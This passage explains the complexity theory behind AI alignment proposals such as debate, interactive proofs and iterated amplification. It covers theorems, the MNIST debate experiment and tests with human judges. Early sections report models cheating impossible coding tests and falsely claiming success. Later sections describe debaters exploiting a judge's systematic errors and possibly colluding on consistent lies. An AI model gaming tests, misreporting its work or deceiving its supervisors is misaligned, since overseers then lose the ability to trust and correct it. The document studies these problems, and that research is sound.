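# Complexity theory in AI alignment research: what it predicted and how the predictions held up

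## Complexity classes, interactive proofs and the supervision of stronger AI

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve them. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI drew on theorems about interactive proofs to argue that people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves by having two such systems debate in front of a human judge.

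Companies train large language models partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This works only if raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes raters who mark down a correct answer because they can't follow it, which discourages the model from going beyond what they understand. It is probably worse when a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that a model might learn in this way to give systematically flawed answers that exploit human biases.

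*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. The paper's main concern is tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety. It also cites company figures on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. On an impossible task, the experimenter knows beforehand that any report of success is false, but this check is unavailable on a task whose answer nobody knows.

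Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and they use the same term for the proposed solutions, which are methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and co-authors used it in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and co-authors used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The complexity-theoretic approach mostly treats these as one problem, because it models both a supervisor who lacks time and one who lacks skill as a party that can perform only a limited number of computational steps. The same paper reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

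### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, *n*. They call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps stays below some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The class P (polynomial time) contains the problems that have an efficient algorithm. Multiplication is one example, since the schoolbook method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps.

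NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives Sudoku as an example. Filling in a very large grid may take an enormous search, but checking a filled grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though nearly all complexity theorists believe it. A filled grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that a puzzle has none. Statements like "this puzzle has no solution" belong to coNP, the counterpart of NP.

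PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. Finding perfect play in the board game Hex is one such problem. Two players take turns claiming cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The usual 11 × 11 board has 121 cells, and the number of orders in which players could fill them has 201 digits. A program that works through these orders one at a time needs to store only the current line of play, which is at most 121 moves, because it can overwrite each line with the next. Aaronson explains that memory differs from time in this way because a computer can reuse memory cells but can't reuse time.

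Between NP and PSPACE lies a ladder of classes, the polynomial hierarchy. A Sudoku asks a question with a single "there is": there is a filling that passes the check. The chess problem "White to play and mate in two" has more layers. There is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move that gives mate. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" goes up one level. If *q* is the question and *H* an efficient check, a question at the second level has the form

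$$\exists x\ \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)$$

or, in words, there is a move *x* such that for every reply *y* the check succeeds. P is level zero and NP is level one. The chess problem shows only the shape of such questions, since a player has few enough legal moves that a computer can try them all. The levels become hard when a "move" can be a long string of text, with exponentially many possibilities.

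Each level of the hierarchy has a fixed number of switches. If the number can grow with the size of the question, as the number of moves in Hex grows with the board, the class is PSPACE. So P is contained in NP, NP in the hierarchy, and the hierarchy in PSPACE. Theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but they haven't proved it for any of them.

### Interactive proofs

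A proof is ordinarily something that one person writes down and another reads, such as a filled Sudoku grid. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff asked what would change if the reader could ask questions. In their model, a powerful but untrusted *prover* argues for a claim to a *verifier*, which is trusted but limited to polynomial time and may toss coins.

A standard example of an interactive proof involves Victor, who is colour-blind, and Peggy, who isn't. Victor holds two balls that look identical to him, and Peggy says that one is red and the other green. Victor puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks Peggy whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Peggy is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, so she has a one in two chance of being right each round and about a one in a million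 chance of being right 20 times in a row. Enough correct answers therefore convince Victor that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) states two conditions that such a protocol must meet. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions hardly matter, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome reduces the error towards zero.

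Victor needs the coin because if Peggy could predict his questions, she could work out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as a written proof. Arora and Barak show that verifiers without coins can check exactly the problems in NP, however long they talk. Peggy must also be unable to see behind Victor's back. Aaronson points out that, in a similar protocol for telling two networks apart, the proof can convince the verifier only as far as the verifier already believes that the prover cannot peek.

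### IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with one prover. Theorists did not expect it to be very large. According to Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, theorists had suspected that even a verifier with two provers could not check answers to the hardest problems in coNP, and had proved this for computers with access to a certain kind of black box. Late in 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found interactive proofs for coNP, and within two weeks Adi Shamir had extended their method to all of PSPACE. The result, IP = PSPACE, means that a polynomial-time verifier that can flip coins and question a single all-powerful prover it does not trust can check the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE.

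The easier half of the result is that only problems solvable with polynomial memory have interactive proofs. Given the verifier's program, a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, choose the prover's best reply at each point, and so compute the highest acceptance probability any prover could reach.

The harder half rests on a trick with polynomials, which is easiest to see for a counting problem. Suppose the prover claims that a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables comes out true for exactly *K* of the 2ⁿ possible settings. The verifier has no time to count. Both parties instead translate the formula into a polynomial *g* that equals 1 on the settings that make the formula true and 0 on the rest, and they do all arithmetic modulo a prime *p* larger than 2ⁿ. The claim then reads

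$$\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n)=K.$$

The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover sends the sum with the first variable left open. This is a polynomial *s*(*X*) in one variable, short enough to write down.
2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *K*, picks a random number *r* below *p*, and asks the prover to justify the value *s*(*r*). That is a claim of the same form as the original, with one variable fewer.
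3. After *n* rounds no variables are left, and the verifier computes *g* at a single point by itself.

A prover that lied about *K* has to send a false polynomial in the first round, or the check in step 2 fails. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* of the *p* possible values of *r*, so the random choice almost certainly leaves the prover with a new false claim to defend. This repeats each round until the last claim, which the verifier can check. Over the whole protocol, the verifier accepts a false *K* with probability at most *nd*/*p*. Shamir found a way to keep the degrees small when the claim alternates between "there is" and "for every", as claims in PSPACE do.

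Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, recalled that the result surprised theorists "in more ways than one", and Babai titled his paper *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. The game of Hex illustrates why. A winning strategy on a large board has to cover every possible reply to every move, so it may be far too big for anyone to write down. Yet a verifier that plays Hex badly can become almost certain that such a strategy exists after a short exchange with a prover that may be lying.

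Babai, Fortnow and Lund then determined what a verifier gains from a second prover. The verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, like a detective with two suspects in separate cells. They proved that MIP, the class of problems with proofs of this kind, equals NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, whose problems can have solutions that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. One such problem is whether a given set of tiles, with rules about which edges may touch, can cover a square floor 2ⁿ tiles wide. For *n* = 50 the floor holds about 10³⁰ tiles. A polynomial encoding of the tiling makes even one misplaced tile show up almost everywhere, so the verifier can ask the provers about a few randomly chosen places and compare their answers without ever reading the whole tiling.

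MIP = NEXP takes a verifier beyond NP, because theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. IP = PSPACE does so only if NP and PSPACE differ, which is unproved. Debate is a different model from MIP because its two provers oppose each other, whereas both provers in MIP want the verifier to accept.

### What the theorems imply about a single task

All of these results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about any one task of fixed size. Ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku and 11 × 11 Hex are trivially in P, because a gigantic table of answers would solve them in a fixed number of steps. The label "efficient" can also mislead at realistic sizes. Aaronson gives the example of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which the theory counts as inefficient but which would be much faster in practice than an "efficient" one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. So nobody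 can deduce from IP = PSPACE whether a lawyer could check a particular 200-page contract in an afternoon by questioning the system that wrote it, or how many questions that would take.

Complexity classes also describe the worst case. This makes them a weaker guide to difficulty in practice, since a problem can be hard in general while most of the instances people meet are easy. But worst-case analysis is useful for soundness, because a supervisor who suspects the prover of being both clever and dishonest needs a guarantee that covers every false claim and every strategy the prover might use.

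Aaronson defends the theory on the grounds that polynomial time has matched "feasible in practice" often enough to be useful, and argues that people who reject the conclusions of the best available approximate theory should explain where it fails. That seems a fair standard for using these theorems in alignment. They show that someone who can't work out an answer may still, in principle, be able to check it, and that as tasks grow, the computation needed to check by interaction can grow far more slowly than the computation needed by the best known ways of doing the work alone. A sceptic about a particular human judge and AI system can accept both points and still say which assumption fails: that the constants are small enough, that the prover has unlimited computing power, or that the judge follows its program without error.

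### Human as verifier, AI as prover

In alignment terms, the human is the verifier and the AI system is the prover. Irving and colleagues began with ordinary training methods. If a model learns by imitating people, someone has to be able to demonstrate the task, which corresponds to P. If it learns from people's ratings, they only have to recognise success, which corresponds to NP. For example, a person may have no idea how to move a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but can still see whether it landed one. Saunders and colleagues later stated the underlying assumption that humans have some fixed computational ability while models can learn to have any amount. They also placed AI-written critiques one level further up the hierarchy, because a judge who has help from a critic is in effect asking whether there is an answer such that every critique of it fails, which is a question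 of the "there is, for every" form.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe the same arrangement with a language model that drafts legal contracts. Someone has to judge each draft to produce a training label, but having a person read every long contract in full would be far too expensive, so the goal is a protocol that needs very few human judgements per label. They also explain that the classical theorems do not carry over directly, because those theorems require a problem with an exact mathematical description, like the formula that the prover and verifier turn into a polynomial above, and human judgement has no such description. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged that their complexity arguments "are analogies only".

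When an interactive proof is translated into a training method, the verifier's decision to accept or reject becomes the model's reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of getting a reliable reward signal from a supervisor who may be less capable than the model. The prover is no longer a fixed opponent, because each verdict changes it a little, over many rounds. Random errors by the judge do limited harm, since a model that wins two times in three by being honest still gets more reward than one that wins one time in three by lying. Systematic errors do more harm. If the judge reliably accepts some type of false claim, each acceptance rewards the model for making it, and training will produce more claims of that type.

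## How debate was derived from PSPACE

A judge who works alone ends up rewarding every flaw that escapes notice. Irving and colleagues proposed training a second AI system to point the flaws out, and rewarding it when it succeeds. They set this up as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
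4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The debates are for training. Afterwards the system can state its answer without a debate, as in step 2. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model that improves by self-play, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go. Each picks the answer it expects to be able to defend, and neither is told to lie. The hope is that both learn to pick the true answer.

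The paper's running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, Alice has no answer, and Bali wins. A full case for Bali would cover every objection, every reply to each objection and so on, which makes a tree of arguments far too large to read. The debate follows a single path through that tree, leaving out the beaches, the price and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice is a strong debater, she chose the objection most likely to succeed, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether an opening move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game. If the players are weak, the score is little evidence of whether the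 opening move was good.

Short debates work only if the judge enforces a rule that people may find odd. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so Alice can't switch to Hawaii once Bali has beaten Alaska. A debater also loses if the opponent refutes any one of its points, however good the rest are. Otherwise a liar could make ten claims at once, and the debate could end before the honest side had answered them all. The rule works badly for cases built from many weak pieces of evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece.

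### From rounds of argument to PSPACE

To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The number of statements the judge hears before the verdict then determines which questions the game can settle.

| Statements | Question the game settles | Complexity class | Training method |
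|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | second level of the hierarchy | two-round games |
| *n*, fixed | *n* alternating choices | *n*th level of the hierarchy | *n*-round games |
| polynomially many | as many alternating choices as the question needs | PSPACE | games of variable length |

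The first two rows correspond to learning from demonstrations and from ratings. From the third row on, an opponent replies before the judge decides.

The last row is the paper's Theorem 1: for any problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, solves *L*. The proof takes two lines. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has an efficient check *H* and a polynomial number of turns *n* such that

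$$q\in L \iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the value at each "there is", while Bob argues for "no" and chooses the value at each "for every". Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. So with *H* as the judge, the winner under optimal play gives the right answer. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can play through all possible debates one at a time, as it can with games of Hex. The slogan DEBATE = PSPACE summarizes these two results.

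The derivation relies on the textbook theorem, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why that theorem holds. A computer with polynomial memory may run for an exponential number of steps, say 2^*m*, but a snapshot of its memory is short enough to write down. Alice claims that the computer ends by answering "yes", and she writes down the snapshot from halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob names that half. Alice then writes down the snapshot from the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After *m* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

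This argument is much easier than the proof that IP = PSPACE because Bob helps the judge. Without Bob, a judge who picked a half at random each time would find a single error hidden among 2^*m* steps with probability 1 in 2^*m*. Interactive proofs with a single prover solve this problem by encoding the claim as a polynomial. Debate doesn't need the encoding or any random coin flips, because Bob already knows where the error is and wants to reveal it.

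Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated how little of the debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out the judge's own calculation step by step, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes *m* logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. The paper puts this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, leaving out the constants. A judge whose calculation took a trillion operations would still read at most about 43 bits. Strictly, the result concerns PSPACE/poly, a variant of PSPACE that allows some fixed advice for each input length. The debaters still need unlimited computing power, and the number of bits doesn't measure how long a person takes to understand them.

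### Counting primes by argument

The paper's best example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are six up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge asks her to split each disputed count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and checks that the two parts add up to it, rather than counting the primes directly.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
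|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, for instance by calling 9 a prime, but Bob would have challenged the ranges that contained it. If she had said six and split every count truthfully, Bob would have ended at a number she was right about whichever ranges he challenged, so her best opening move is to give the true count.

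The number of challenges grows very slowly with the size of the range. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) numbers, Bob makes 100 challenges and the judge still checks only one number. The debaters do the counting, and the best known algorithm for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for this range.

Irving and colleagues applied the same halving to a long simulation, such as a physical system evolving in time. Alice gives the state at the end and in the middle, and Bob picks the half that contains a mistake. This fails if each step involves chance, because Alice can choose random fluctuations that make every step look plausible but lead to an extremely improbable final state. Bob then has no bad step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the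 resulting game, and left the problem open.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, so the theorist can design the judge. This is a mild assumption for formal problems, because theorists can translate every problem in PSPACE into one standard problem and use the same simple judge for all of them. But one of the paper's sample questions, about a job applicant's CV, is "Should we interview Eve?", and nobody knows how to translate that into a formula. The judge for such a question is whoever is available, with that person's own standards.

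The judge in the theorem also never makes a mistake. A single mistake can change the result, as a longer prime count shows. There are 31 primes up to 128, but suppose the judge believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. If Alice truthfully answers 31, Bob can repeatedly challenge the half that contains 91 until the judge checks 91 and rules against her. The winning answer is now 32. The judge is wrong about only one number in 128, but under optimal play the debate always gives a false total because the debaters can steer it to that number.

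Optimal play is just as strict a condition. If Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16 and Bob challenges the range 1–8, where her count is correct, he fails to expose her false claim. In the debate over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, he has to choose correctly 100 times in a row. The theorem doesn't cover debaters who are very good but not optimal, and it doesn't address whether any training method would produce good ones.

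Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes limited but error-free judges and debaters with unlimited computing power. They called the complexity arguments "analogies only" and said they did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that, at least in theory, progress might be limited only by the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them, not by the supervision. They wrote that whether this carried over to real judges and real models was an empirical question.

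### Convincing a classifier with six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran one quantitative experiment, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, and few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. Later researchers call this design information asymmetry. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal.

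The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel of their choice and couldn't lie about it. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and the player whose digit the network then rated higher won. In the other version, the liar could keep changing the claimed digit and won if the network picked any wrong one.

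| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps because the honest player can choose different pixels against each lie. An honest player who knows that the opponent is arguing for a 6 can reveal the top right corner, which most 6s leave empty. The judge also chooses between two digits instead of ten, but the scoring keeps this from giving the honest player an advantage by itself. The researchers played nine games for each image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. For a fixed set of pixels, beating all nine rivals one by one is the same as being the network's top choice out of ten, so the comparison with the random baseline is fair.

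The experiment supports the idea that truth has an advantage when both sides play well, but it is weak evidence about human judges. The judge was a network trained on random pixels, so it had no opinions or emotions that a debater could exploit. It also didn't account for the pixels having been chosen by an interested party. A human judge might be more suspicious, or might be much easier to mislead with words, which can be false in a way that the pixels in this game couldn't be. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues wrote that such models only "metaphorically represent humans".

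The debaters also chose their moves by tree search rather than by learning, trying 10,000 continuations per move on the judge itself. With a human judge, a debater would have to try them on a model trained to predict that person's verdicts. The experiment therefore approximates optimal play against a known judge, but it does not test whether training would produce such play.

The lies that succeeded in the debates were mostly 5s passed off as 8s and 4s passed off as 9s, whereas the network's errors on random pixels showed no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably a side effect of allowing only non-black pixels, since an honest player who could show black pixels could refute an 8 by revealing black where an 8 has ink. Whatever the cause, the liar had found the judge's systematic weaknesses, much as Bob finds the number 91.

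Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, used the same images in a different game. Their agents earned reward for showing the judge as few pixels as possible, but lost it if another agent could change the verdict by revealing more. The judge's accuracy stayed above 98.5% with an average of 35 pixels. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov presented the game as a simple demonstration of their reward scheme, with pixels again serving as an analogy for arguments, and then ran a practical test with language models.

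### Why commitments matter

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the pixel game mathematically. The world is a long list of features, the answer to the question depends on some of them, and each debater may reveal the true value of *N* features. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores the possibility that the debaters are selecting evidence. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the error in the worst case is as large as possible.

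Their examples of failure resemble real arguments. If the question is whether every item on a list is in order, the honest side has to show every item, while the liar only has to avoid mentioning them. If the question is whether an odd or even number of switches are on, the answer depends on the last hidden switch. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off stays at fifty-fifty until that switch is revealed, and one who expects most switches to be off confidently changes their answer each time another "on" switch appears. A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the honest side one or more turns to explain away.

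These debaters can only reveal raw facts. They can't claim that "there are three primes between 9 and 16" and be held to it. Kovařík and Carey thought that such high-level claims and commitments were probably critical to the success of debate, and the primes example supports this. If Alice could only show the judge one number at a time, she would have to go through every number up to 16 to settle the count. With claims about whole ranges, four challenges are enough. The hopeless puzzle about switches similarly becomes easy once Alice has to state whether the number of "on" switches in each half is odd or even. In the MNIST games, making the liar commit also raised the honest player's win rate, by 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six.

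The model also gives a practical test, which is that if the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. In the MNIST games with four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest player won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With a committed liar, the gap shrank to about three points, with the honest player winning 83.8% of the time when moving first and 86.7% when moving second.

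### Five predictions and the authors' own doubts

Irving and colleagues drew conclusions for real systems that go well beyond the theorem. Five of them are definite enough to test:

1. **Lying is harder than refuting a lie.** This is the paper's central claim, and the authors note that its truth in any given setting is an empirical matter.
2. **More rounds settle harder questions.** Each extra statement moves the game one level up the polynomial hierarchy.
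3. **Above some threshold of judge quality, the judge is no longer the limit.** Beyond it, in the paper's words, debate is "practically limited only by capacity".
4. **Self-play training finds the honest equilibrium.** In every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and ordinary training methods get close to such a state and stay there.
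5. **The resulting systems lose little capability.** At equilibrium they are about as strong as systems trained with no safety measures.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) gave some informal evidence from people for the claim about lying. On a website built for the paper, two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass. She could then reply that grass would continue above or below it, so each new lie had to fit more facts. The honest side usually won. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving co-wrote, warned that this might not carry over to AI. A judge could expose a human liar by asking both sides to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, because people find it hard to invent details quickly, but an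 AI debater might not have that difficulty.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepted that debate rests on this claim about lying, but asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues had similar concerns, and gave one section the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because there was no independent test of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

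More rounds help only if the judge can follow them. The paper imagines a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether one statement about a "free functor" follows from three others. Someone who knows no category theory could in principle check the logic without understanding the terms. The paper predicts that readers will find this uncomfortable, and raises the possibility that a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't. A judge who can keep only three of a hundred statements in mind is still enough for DEBATE = PSPACE, but is probably more prone to error. If the judge's opinion still flips with every statement at the end, more statements aren't settling the question. This is easy to measure by asking the judge during the debate. For questions too hard to resolve in the time allowed, the paper says judges should reward a debater who admits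 ignorance and successfully defends the admission, though debate would be useless if that always won.

The threshold of judge quality has the weakest support of the five. Irving and colleagues infer it from the PSPACE argument, but the theorem covers only perfect judges and doesn't model degrees of judge quality. Taken literally, it requires little skill, since the judge may only have to check one step, but it also requires perfect reliability, which no human has. Irving and colleagues worried mainly about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a concern that later experiments tested. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that works. They suggested taking majority votes among judges, training judges, and selecting people who judge well. A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*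 described the threshold as "only intuition". It might differ from question to question or have a wide grey area around it, and nobody knew which side of it people were on. With a judge below the threshold, debate would amplify the judge's biases, because the best strategy would be to exploit them.

"AI safety via debate" pointed to the success of self-play in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 as evidence that training could work, but identified no theory that explains why self-play should settle on optimal play. It described a harmful cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Practising against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. A losing debater may also gamble on a misleading argument because it has nothing to lose.

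Debate may also make a model less capable, if defending an answer takes more capacity than producing it. Irving and colleagues saw some reason for hope, because ordinary training often needs a helper network anyway and looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. They also argued that people may not want answers that no one can explain, and that waiting somewhat longer for a trustworthy system could be acceptable. They were blunter in OpenAI's announcement, where they wrote that systems trained to debate use more computation than those trained to answer directly, so debate could lose out to less safe methods that need less computation.

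## Amplification and the ranking of proposals by complexity class

In a debate, the judge follows one path through a tree of arguments too large to read. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a related method, iterated amplification, that uses the whole tree. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI model answer those, and the person combines their answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

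Counting primes shows how this builds up. Suppose a person can only add and tell whether a single number is prime. To count the primes up to 16, the person asks one copy of the model about 1–8 and another about 9–16, then adds the two counts. At first the model's answers are random, so they don't help. But the person can answer questions about single numbers without help, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model to count primes in ranges of two numbers, and once the model has learned those, ranges of four, and so on.

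Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time:

1. A person answers sample questions with the model's help, asking a fixed number of subquestions one after another before giving a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with the main model's help, answers many more questions.
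4. The main model learns to predict those answers without any help.

The way the person splits questions and combines the results is the only standard for a good answer, since the model has no answer key. This is useful when a question involves values as well as facts. If the task is to compare two transit designs for a city, copies of the model can estimate construction costs or look for neighbourhoods that one design serves badly, while the person decides how much each consideration counts. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because the answer from ten copies working together is worth learning from if it is even slightly better than one copy's.

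### Tests of the decomposition assumption

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, in which a hand-written program played the person.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the repeats, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
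| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Ask for the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
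| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks. It was at most modestly slower to learn than a model trained on the correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed at most 24,000 queries to the program, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. That difference would matter a great deal if a person had to supply the answers.

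These results are good evidence that training can be stable even though the model learns from a changing target. But the program always split questions sensibly, and it received correct answers to the simplest ones. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested this with people. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants spotted implausible steps in some arguments for false claims, but they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

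Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People supplied example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the book, because at the higher levels they worked from the summaries below. Other people, who had read the books, then rated the final summaries out of seven. Summaries written by people averaged roughly six. About 5% of the ratings for the model's summaries were sixes, and about 15% were fives.

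So people could supervise summaries of a text they hadn't read, but the summaries were usually worse than ones people wrote themselves, and many read like lists of events. Splitting a novel into sections also loses information in a way that splitting a range of numbers doesn't. A clue in a detective story may look trivial to someone who sees only the page it is on, and if the summary of that page leaves it out, nobody working from that summary can put it back.

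### The tree of humans consulting humans

If every stage of amplification worked perfectly, the final model would give exactly the answers of an enormous imaginary organisation. The person at the top could consult copies of themselves, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on. Researchers call this tree of people HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

To analyze the tree, theorists model each person as a polynomial-time algorithm, as Irving and colleagues did with the judge. The tree can then solve any problem in PSPACE, as debate can. For example, take a formula with *n* variables, each 0 or 1, introduced alternately by "there is" and "for every". The person at the top asks one copy whether the rest of the formula holds if the first variable is 0, and another copy whether it holds if that variable is 1. For "there is", one yes is enough, and for "for every", both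 answers must be yes. The copies do the same with the second variable. After *n* levels, every variable has a value, and each person at the bottom only has to check whether the formula holds.

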